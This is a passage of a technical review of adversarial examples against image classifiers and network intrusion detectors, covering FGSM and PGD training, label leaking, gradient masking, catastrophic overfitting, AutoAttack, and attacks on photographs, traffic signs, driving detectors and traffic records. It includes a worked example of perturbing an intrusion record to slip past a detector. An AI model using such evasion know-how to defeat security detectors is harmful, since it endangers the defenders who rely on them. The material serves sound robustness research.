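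Three other networks classified most of the images correctly when the perturbation was small, but their accuracy fell below 5% as the perturbation grew. By then the original content was gone, and only the network used to compute the gradients still gave the original label.

### What the sizes mean per pixel

It is hard to say how large these changes are because the paper describes the limit as an ℓ2 norm in one place but compares an ℓ∞ distance with it in another. An ℓ∞ distance of 10,000 is impossible for pixels between 0 and 255. The paper also suggests dividing the size by the number of steps to get α. An input to Inception v3 normally has 268,203 numbers. The table shows what each reading would mean for NI-FGSM.

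| Stated size | Typical total change per number, if the size is ℓ2 | Change per number in each step, if α = size/250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 levels | 4 levels |
| 2,000 | 3.9 levels | 8 levels |
| 5,000 | 9.7 levels | 20 levels |
| 10,000 | 19.3 levels | 40 levels |

The ℓ2 reading doesn't fit the pictures. A change of 19 levels is only a little more than the 16 that Kurakin and colleagues regarded as slight noise, yet Nie and colleagues describe images of size 10,000 as completely blurred. Steps of 40 levels would explain the blur, but then the two methods aren't comparable, because in NI-FGM an α of 40 is the Euclidean length of the entire step, or about 0.08 levels per number. Steps that small, taken to make a label more probable, should almost never change the predicted label, so it would be odd for NI-FGM to fail on 35% of the images. The code may scale the two methods in some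 other way. Measured ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances for the finished images, after clipping, would show how much each method actually changed them.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failures at large sizes to the distance from the original image, which makes it easier to cross a boundary. Step length seems to matter more. With the size fixed at 10,000, increasing the number of steps from 250 to 400 shortened each step and raised NI-FGSM's success rate from about 81% to 97%. Both momentum methods reached 99% at 250 steps with equal weight on all past gradients. The lower rates therefore reflect the search method more than how far the region with that label extends.

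The phenomenon is also less new than the title suggests. Liang and colleagues had already cited 2015 work in which networks gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, and Salvatore and colleagues produced such images from random noise. It isn't clear that starting from a photograph of a dog matters when the result no longer looks like one. Running the same number of steps towards "dog" from noise, or from a photograph of a bus, would show whether it does.

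### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output. A network needs some invariance, since a dog is still a dog in dimmer light, but it can have too much. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that one can arbitrarily change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. According to the paper, the logits hold only a small part of the information that people use to tell the classes apart.

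Nie and colleagues' images are related to invariance-based adversarial examples, in which an image's true label changes but the network's prediction doesn't. One example would be a digit that people now read as a 3 but the network still classifies as an 8. Nie and colleagues' steps instead raise the evidence for the original label while the picture turns into noise, so the logits change and the final image has no obvious true label. Misclassifying the digit is a clearer mistake than making a confident prediction on noise, because the digit has a correct label.

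This distinction matters for choosing ε, because keeping the same label is correct only while the picture still shows the same thing. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist perturbations of a given size are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked models whose predictions were mathematically guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a set limit. They found perturbations within that limit that changed the class according to human labellers, so the guarantee ensured that the models got those images wrong.

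## Tests on defended classifiers, and how one-step results mislead

Training a classifier on FGSM examples almost always raises its accuracy under FGSM. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers found several ways this can happen without the classifier becoming any harder to fool with other attacks of the same size.

### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a loss that gives equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version:

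$$\tfrac12\, J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12\, J\big(\theta,\; x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; y\big)$$

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut an enlarged network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. The defended network's average confidence on the attacked digits it misclassified was still 81.4%.

In logistic regression, training on FGSM examples minimises the exact worst-case loss derived earlier, which includes the penalty ε‖*w*‖₁. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖*w*‖₁ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty is inside the exponential, so it fades once the model is confident enough. If *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is 10 and ε‖*w*‖₁ is 2, the worst-case loss is only 0.0003, while weight decay would still add its full penalty. On maxout networks, a weight decay coefficient of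 just 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the defended network with examples computed on the undefended one, and it misclassified 19.6% of them. This transfer attack caused about 170 more errors per 10,000 digits than the attack that used the defended network's own gradients, too many to put down to chance. That is odd, because an attack that uses a network's own gradients should cause more errors than a transfer attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, later cited this result as a hint that networks defended this way remain open to transfer attacks.

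In theory, training on scaled raw-gradient steps has an advantage over training on sign steps because a weight update can take into account how the attack will change in response. The sign function prevents this because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried training on scaled raw gradients and got a much weaker benefit, perhaps because the examples were easier.

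Kurakin and colleagues tried ℓ2-normalised steps on ImageNet. Under a one-step attack towards the least likely class at ε = 16, the resulting network scored 22.5%, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network that had trained for longer. However, their formula gives the whole ℓ2 perturbation a Euclidean length of at most 16 brightness levels, which is about 500 times shorter than a sign step with the same ε. The result therefore mostly reflects how small the training perturbations were. (Rozsa and colleagues, who fine-tuned on raw-gradient digits, found little difference between the two kinds of step.)

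### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and another on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, and tested each with the attack it was trained on.

| Trained and tested with | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One sign step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

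The FGSM-trained network does better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, which is simple enough that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label.

A two-class linear model shows how a perturbation can reveal the label. The sign step subtracts the pattern ε·sign(*w*) from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1. A network that detects this pattern can identify the class without using the rest of the image.

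Label leaking disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. It also disappeared with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness, and suggest using the network's own prediction instead. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that starting from a random point, or targeting a class easily confused with the true one, also prevents leaking.

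Using the predicted label is only a partial fix, because it changes the perturbation only for images that the network misclassifies. For the others, the predicted label is the true label. The change should stop accuracy from rising far above the clean level, but a high score could still be misleading.

The choice between true and predicted labels makes a large difference in training, though. In a separate comparison under FGSM at ε = 8, an undefended network scored 37.9%, a network trained with predicted labels scored 40.9%, and an FGSM-trained network scored 85.3%. The two sets of training examples differ only on images that the network misclassifies at that point in training, so leaked labels probably account for much of the FGSM-trained network's score.

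Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found that it also leaked labels, but at most 79 out of 10,000. Ordinary errors under attack far outnumbered these leaks, which explains why nobody had noticed them.

### Masked gradients

Avoiding label leaking didn't make the ImageNet networks robust. Kurakin and colleagues' main defended network had 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack towards the least likely class at ε = 16. When they repeated the step, accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the undefended network's 0.7%. The cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attack a poor direction although misclassified images still exist nearby.

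A loss curve with a single feature shows how this works. Suppose the attacker can change the feature by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| Change in levels | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.95 |

With two classes, any loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer, so moving right easily fools the classifier. But at the clean image, the loss falls slightly to the right, so FGSM moves left, where the loss reaches 0.10 and the answer stays correct. The gradient is accurate at the clean image but describes the curve only within one level of it.

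Tramèr and colleagues point out that one-step training can reach a low training loss in two very different ways. The network can remove the high loss near the clean image, which makes it robust, or it can keep that high loss and develop a small bend in the loss surface close to the image that sends the attack in the wrong direction.

They found signs of such bends in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a repeated attack reached on an undefended Inception v3, but only 7% on the defended network. The defended network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the undefended one, so a flat loss doesn't explain the attack's failure.

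### Starting from a random point

Tramèr and colleagues designed a one-step attack that first moves each feature of the clean image by +α or −α at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes a sign step of size ε − α. In the one-feature example with α = 4, a random move to +4 leads to +8 and the attack succeeds, while a random move to −4 leads back to 0 and it fails.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256, with α = ε/2. All three attacks target the least likely class. Both networks have an error rate of 22.0% on clean images.

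| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random move, then one sign step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two sign steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Starting with a random move made the attack cause more errors on all five networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested. If the loss were linear, the random move would contribute nothing on average, and the attack would lose half its gain. On the defended network, a random first move even worked better than a first move along the gradient.

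The defended network also had a lower error rate on perturbations computed with its own gradients (26.6%) than on those computed with the gradients of four other networks (35.2% to 36.3%).

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, so the network in training can't weaken them by distorting its own loss surface. With this training, the error rate in their strictest test of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate under the network's own one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. A test using only each network's own one-step attack would therefore have wrongly ranked the ensemble-trained network as less robust to transfer attacks. Neither network resisted attacks that combined its own gradients with a random start or repeated steps.

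### Training with PGD

Another remedy is to train on a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues argued for PGD from random starting points, and the one-feature curve shows why the starts matter. With steps of 2 levels, PGD from −4 moves to −2 and then to 0, where the slope points back toward −2, so it alternates between −2 and 0 forever. A start chosen uniformly at random between −8 and +8 succeeds 44% of the time, so at least one of ten independent starts finds the mistake 99.7% of the time.

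Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses points with much higher loss by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar and had no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist other attacks that use only gradients. They acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could still exist.

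The table gives the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest setting | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Even on these networks, FGSM overestimates accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, though these gaps are small compared with those under gradient masking. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks had no robustness to PGD. With a smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM training to work.

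PGD training needs a larger network, and small networks sometimes predicted the same class for every image. It is also slow, because seven-step PGD needs eight backward passes per batch, including one to update the weights, while FGSM training needs two.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training can produce real robustness if each perturbation starts from a random point. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

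| Training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
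| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random-start version took 12 minutes to train and the PGD version took 69. The two zeros are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. The network is moderately robust for many epochs (passes through the training data), then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, while its accuracy under the training attack stays high. They guard against this by running five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopping training if accuracy suddenly falls.

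They also tested small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which doesn't use gradients and so isn't affected by masking. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved that for 96.8% of digits, no allowed change could fool the FGSM-trained network, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. The solver is too slow for larger networks or for ε = 0.3.

The details of the random start matter a lot. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with their own random-start attack scored over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated this kind of training with ten random seeds and averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have worked well and others failed completely. Starting anywhere in the allowed region and taking a full-size step raised the average to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to less than one point.

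### The local-linearity account

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one of these collapses. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training at ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been a good approximation to the stronger attack.

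They measured how linear the loss was by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

where η is drawn evenly from the allowed region. This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

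Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more diverse, since FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel forced to +ε or −ε. The network's accuracy against PGD attacks was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this diversity isn't necessary.

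Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, and shorter perturbations stay closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. With a step of size α from a random point, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7/255. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as the random start. It did, scoring 45.35% compared with 45.60%, while plain FGSM with the full step scored 36.35%. (All three used early stopping.)

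The size of ε largely determines whether training collapses. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to about 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start network scored 0%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at a larger ε. The ImageNet results were less clear. Nothing collapsed at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version failed after three epochs, but plain FGSM didn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat these runs with other seeds.

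The collapse also happened in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so tiny changes switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no individual filter was found to be responsible.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse even at ε = 32/255, but was about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

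### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share, which the network had almost completely stopped using afterward. The loss may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the network overfits to the trigger, much as in label leaking.

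Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its PGD accuracy between 44% and 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% of the PGD accuracy. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument that robust and masked solutions can have almost the same training loss.

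To remedy this, Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. The table compares this method with others on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The scores are accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Training method | Main change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
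| Plain FGSM | – | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| Random start | Starts each step at a random point | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| ZeroGrad | Leaves pixels with negligible derivatives unchanged | 45.94 ± 2.19% |
| N-FGSM | Adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the perturbation | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| GradAlign | Penalises low gradient alignment | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| Pan's method | Resets weights, with extra penalties on the logits | 50.45 ± 0.20% |
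| PGD | – | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | – | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

All methods keep the weights that did best on validation images, so plain FGSM doesn't score zero. ZeroGrad's result suggests that the signs of tiny derivatives, which plain FGSM treats like any others, contribute to the collapse. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy and also lists methods that adapt the step size and methods that penalise "abnormal" adversarial examples.

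Pan's final score is impressive for one-step training, but the evidence for the weight reset is weaker than it looks from the table. The reset took effect in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the CIFAR-100 runs, so most of the gain over other methods comes from the penalties on the logits. Without resets, two of four runs with those penalties collapsed. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift there too.

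### Checks that expose a false result

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that FGSM results are useful in an evaluation only as a possible sign of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several such signs, most of them based on the principle that a stronger attack should never do worse than a weaker one. The table adds a comparison with clean accuracy, which exposes label leaking.

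| Comparison | What a sound test should find | A result that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked images | Accuracy is no higher under attack | 76.6% clean, 88.7% under FGSM (Kurakin and colleagues) |
| Fewer and more gradient steps | More steps cause at least as many errors | 64.8% error with one step after a random move, 58.3% with two steps (Tramèr and colleagues) |
| The model's own gradients and another model's | Its own cause at least as many errors | 26.6% error with its own, 36.3% with another's (Tramèr and colleagues) |
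| Small and large ε | Accuracy never rises and reaches zero | 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 (a 2015 paper that Mądry and colleagues criticise) |
| Gradient attack and random search | Random search finds no mistakes that the gradient attack misses | In the one-feature example, 35% of random points are mistakes and FGSM finds none |

The 70% result can't reflect real robustness, because ε = 0.7 is above the hard limit of 0.5 described earlier. A repeated attack should also keep the most damaging image it finds. Otherwise a later step could undo an earlier success, and the attack could seem weaker than a single-step attack.

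*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests sampling at least 100,000 points in a random search. If the search finds a mistake that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is faulty, but finding none is only weak evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find one quickly.

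Multi-step attacks can also mislead if they take too few steps. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so together they could move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point. Even ten steps aren't always enough. One of Pan's networks kept a high accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images although it had lost its robustness on the test set.

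These checks can show that a result is wrong but not that it is right. Carlini and colleagues therefore also require adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works.

Some developers have rejected such checks as irrelevant to their defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside their threat model, which covered only gradient-based attacks. But a threat model should specify what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255 can choose the change by any method, including at random.

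### Comparing the sign, raw-gradient and loss-lowering steps

Comparing the sign step with the raw-gradient step is unlikely to reveal a misleading gradient, because both steps use the same gradient. In the one-feature example, both move left. If a raw step with a fixed multiplier fails where the sign step succeeds, the gradients may be very short, but measuring their length directly is easier.

The loss-lowering step looks more promising. In the same example it moves right and raises the loss from 0.20 to 2.95, so a step that should make the classifier more confident makes it wrong. On a nearly linear loss this shouldn't happen. The test needs no new gradient, only one more forward pass. Adding the changes from the two opposite steps also gives an estimate of the curvature:

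$$J(x+\delta) + J(x-\delta) - 2J(x) \approx \delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

This is zero for a linear loss and 2.65 in the example.

Some indirect evidence supports using the reverse step to check for gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, where the linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss. But they didn't test the exact reverse of the sign step, and mistakes could lie in many other directions when an image has thousands of features. A long step in any direction can also damage an image, so the test would need random signs of the same size as a control. The reverse step is a plausible check but apparently untested, and even if it works, it could only supplement PGD.

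Researchers have tried to detect masking by comparing gradients at different points. Gradient alignment fell sharply when the model collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's work. Pan found that the cosine between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped, so the fall gives a short warning. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead uses the gap between the losses under FGSM and PGD, which is small early in training and large once masking begins. A low cosine alone doesn't prove masking, though. Tramèr and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.13 on an undefended Inception v3, compared with 0.02 on the defended one.

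### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard evaluation today is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. As *Auto-ART* (2026) describes, it combines four attacks that need no manual tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.
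- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

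*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts which kinds of defence can enter, and its organisers also invite adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tailor defences to AutoAttack. For example, the anti-adversary layer described earlier raised one network's AutoAttack score by almost 19 points without making the network harder to fool.

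On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best entry scored 66.6% in March 2021. By 2023 the record was 71.07%, according to a copy of the table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The network that set it had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with a very large network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June 2026, and listed a Swin-L network (a large vision transformer) by Xu and colleagues first for ImageNet.

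Pan's 50.45%, from November 2026, is much lower than the CIFAR-10 record. Most of the gap probably comes from differences such as network size and extra training data rather than from one-step training, since PGD training with averaged weights scored almost the same on the same small network.

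## Studies of applied systems: photographs, traffic signs, network traffic and vision-language models

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker feeds perturbed values directly to the classifier. Many real systems get their input from a camera, a radio or a network instead, which limits the changes that can reach the model.

### Printed and photographed images

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a network after they are printed and photographed. They attacked the undefended Inception v3 network from their ImageNet sweep, printed clean and attacked images in pairs on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the pictures, and the same network classified them again. The researchers didn't closely control the lighting or camera angle or adapt the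 attack to the camera.

The table gives accuracy on about 100 randomly chosen images per row. The last column is the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that the network classified correctly once the images were photographed. An attack counts as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly.

| Attack | Attacked, digital | Clean, photographed | Attacked, photographed | Destruction rate |
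|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 35.3% | 65.7% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps, true label, ε = 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class, ε = 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

At ε = 16, 87.5% of the successful FGSM images still fooled the network after being printed and photographed. The attack that was strongest on digital images, where it left only 1% accuracy, was the weakest of the three on photographs. The network also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs in the FGSM batch at ε = 16, so some of the errors come from the camera alone. At ε = 2, FGSM lowered accuracy on photographs by only 11 percentage points. Each FGSM destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that no longer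 fooled the network once photographed, was calculated from roughly 35 to 50 images, so the trend with ε is more reliable than any single figure.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. A second test supports this, using only images that the attack had made the network misclassify with at least 80% confidence. Selecting these images lowered accuracy on the photographs to 5.1% for FGSM at ε = 16, but raised it to 87.5% for repeated steps towards the least likely class. The network's high confidence in the images from repeated steps apparently came from fine adjustments that were lost in the photographs. FGSM's larger perturbations may also help, as in transfer attacks.

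They also tried simpler distortions on 1,000 digital images. Changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the successful iterative attacks.

### Traffic signs

Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, attacked a small convolutional network trained on the LISA dataset, which contains 47 kinds of American road sign filmed from a car. They ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on the digital images.

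| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| 0.05 | – | 12.40% |
| 0.10 | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| 0.20 | 11.26% | 4.21% |
| 0.30 | 9.48% | 4.21% |
| 0.60 | 7.29% | – |

PGD lowers accuracy more at an ε of 0.05 than FGSM does at 0.10. But almost all of the drop occurs below the smallest ε in each column, so the curves don't show how small a perturbation would be enough to cause it. The units of ε are also unclear. If the code adds the perturbation after normalising the pixels to between −1 and 1, an ε of 0.10 is about 13 brightness levels. Otherwise it is about 26.

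PGD probably gave identical results at 0.20 and 0.30 because ten steps of 0.02 can move a pixel by at most 0.20 from its starting value. Raising the limit to 0.30 therefore changes nothing unless the attack starts from a random point instead of the clean image.

### Cloud-assisted driving

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) describes a small robot car that streams its camera frames to a server, which detects objects and sends back steering commands. The detector, YOLOv8n, locates and classifies objects, so the attack raises a loss that combines position and class. Precision is the share of the detector's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds.

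| Attack at ε = 0.04 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Both measures fell steadily as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.04. (The paper equates 0.04 with 8/255, but it is slightly more than 10/255.)

Al Islam and El-Wakeel didn't report how the car drove with perturbed frames, so the fall in recall is evidence about the detector only. The car did miss all three stop signs on the track in a test of a different attack, which delayed its network traffic by 150 milliseconds. To perturb the frames, the attacker has to change them inside the server, after the camera has captured them. Someone with that much access could probably send false steering commands directly.

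### What epsilon means for network traffic

A network intrusion detector usually classifies flows, which are summaries of single exchanges between two computers. A flow's features include its duration in seconds, packet count, byte count and protocol. One ε can't apply directly to both seconds and bytes, so researchers rescale the features first, and the meaning of ε depends on the scaling.

- If each feature runs from 0 to 1 between its smallest and largest value in the data, ε = 0.1 means 10% of that range, which is how *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes it. A single enormous flow stretches the range and so allows larger changes to every other flow.
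- If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation.
- If the rescaling takes logarithms first, ε roughly multiplies or divides the feature instead of adding to it.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses logarithms and converts ε back into raw units. At ε = 0.2, the typical changeable feature can nearly double, and at ε = 0.5 it can grow fivefold.

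For an attack on network traffic to be realistic, a real exchange must be able to produce the changed record, and the intrusion must still work. The change doesn't need to be invisible, since nobody looks at a flow the way people look at a picture.

### A sign step on one record

Suppose a linear detector scores a record by adding up its weighted features, and raises an alarm when the score is positive. The record below is a real intrusion with a score of 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the range shown, and ε = 0.1.

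| Feature | Range | Weight | Original | Full sign step | Restricted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 0–100 | −2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Packets sent | 0–125 | −1 | 20 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Bytes sent | 0–20,000 | −3 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bytes sent per second | 0–5,000 | +4 | 300 | 0 | 250 |
| Protocol is TCP | 0–1 | +6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Protocol is UDP | 0–1 | −6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
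| Packets received | 0–50 | +5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The full sign step lowers the score by 2.54, to −0.54, and the alarm doesn't go off. But no network could produce the resulting record. It contains half a packet, a protocol that is 90% TCP and 10% UDP, and 5,000 bytes sent at a rate of zero. The step also changes the number of packets the victim sent back, which the attacker doesn't control.

The restricted step follows the scheme in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), which sorts features into those the attacker may modify, those that must be recalculated from a formula, and those that stay fixed. The attacker changes only the duration, packets sent and bytes sent, rounds the packet count to a whole number, and recalculates the rate as 5,000 / 20 = 250. The score falls by only 0.64, to 1.36, and the detector still gives a probability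 of 0.80 that the traffic is an intrusion.

Recalculating features can also change the best direction for the attacker. Sending more bytes lowers the score directly but also raises the rate, which increases the score. If the rate had a weight of 8 instead of 4, this increase would outweigh the direct effect at the original record, and the attacker would need to send fewer bytes to lower the score. The sign step therefore has to use derivatives that account for the formula used to recalculate the rate.

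### Does the attack survive these rules?

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, applied rules of this kind to attacks on NSL-KDD, an older collection of network records. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial records were invalid. They also attacked several classifiers with examples computed on another network and reported a "severity", apparently the percentage of records that fooled the classifier. Removing invalid records reduced the severity of FGSM from 23.19 to 0.07 against a convolutional network and from 36.09 to 1.61 against a support vector machine.

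This is strong evidence that unrestricted FGSM exaggerates the danger, but it does little to show that the detectors are safe. Grini and colleagues filtered the results of an attack that ignored the rules, whereas a real attacker would follow the rules while searching. FGSM does especially badly under a filter because it changes nearly every feature, and a single invalid value gets the record rejected. An attack that changes only a few features kept much more of its effect, with a severity of 9.98 against the same convolutional network.

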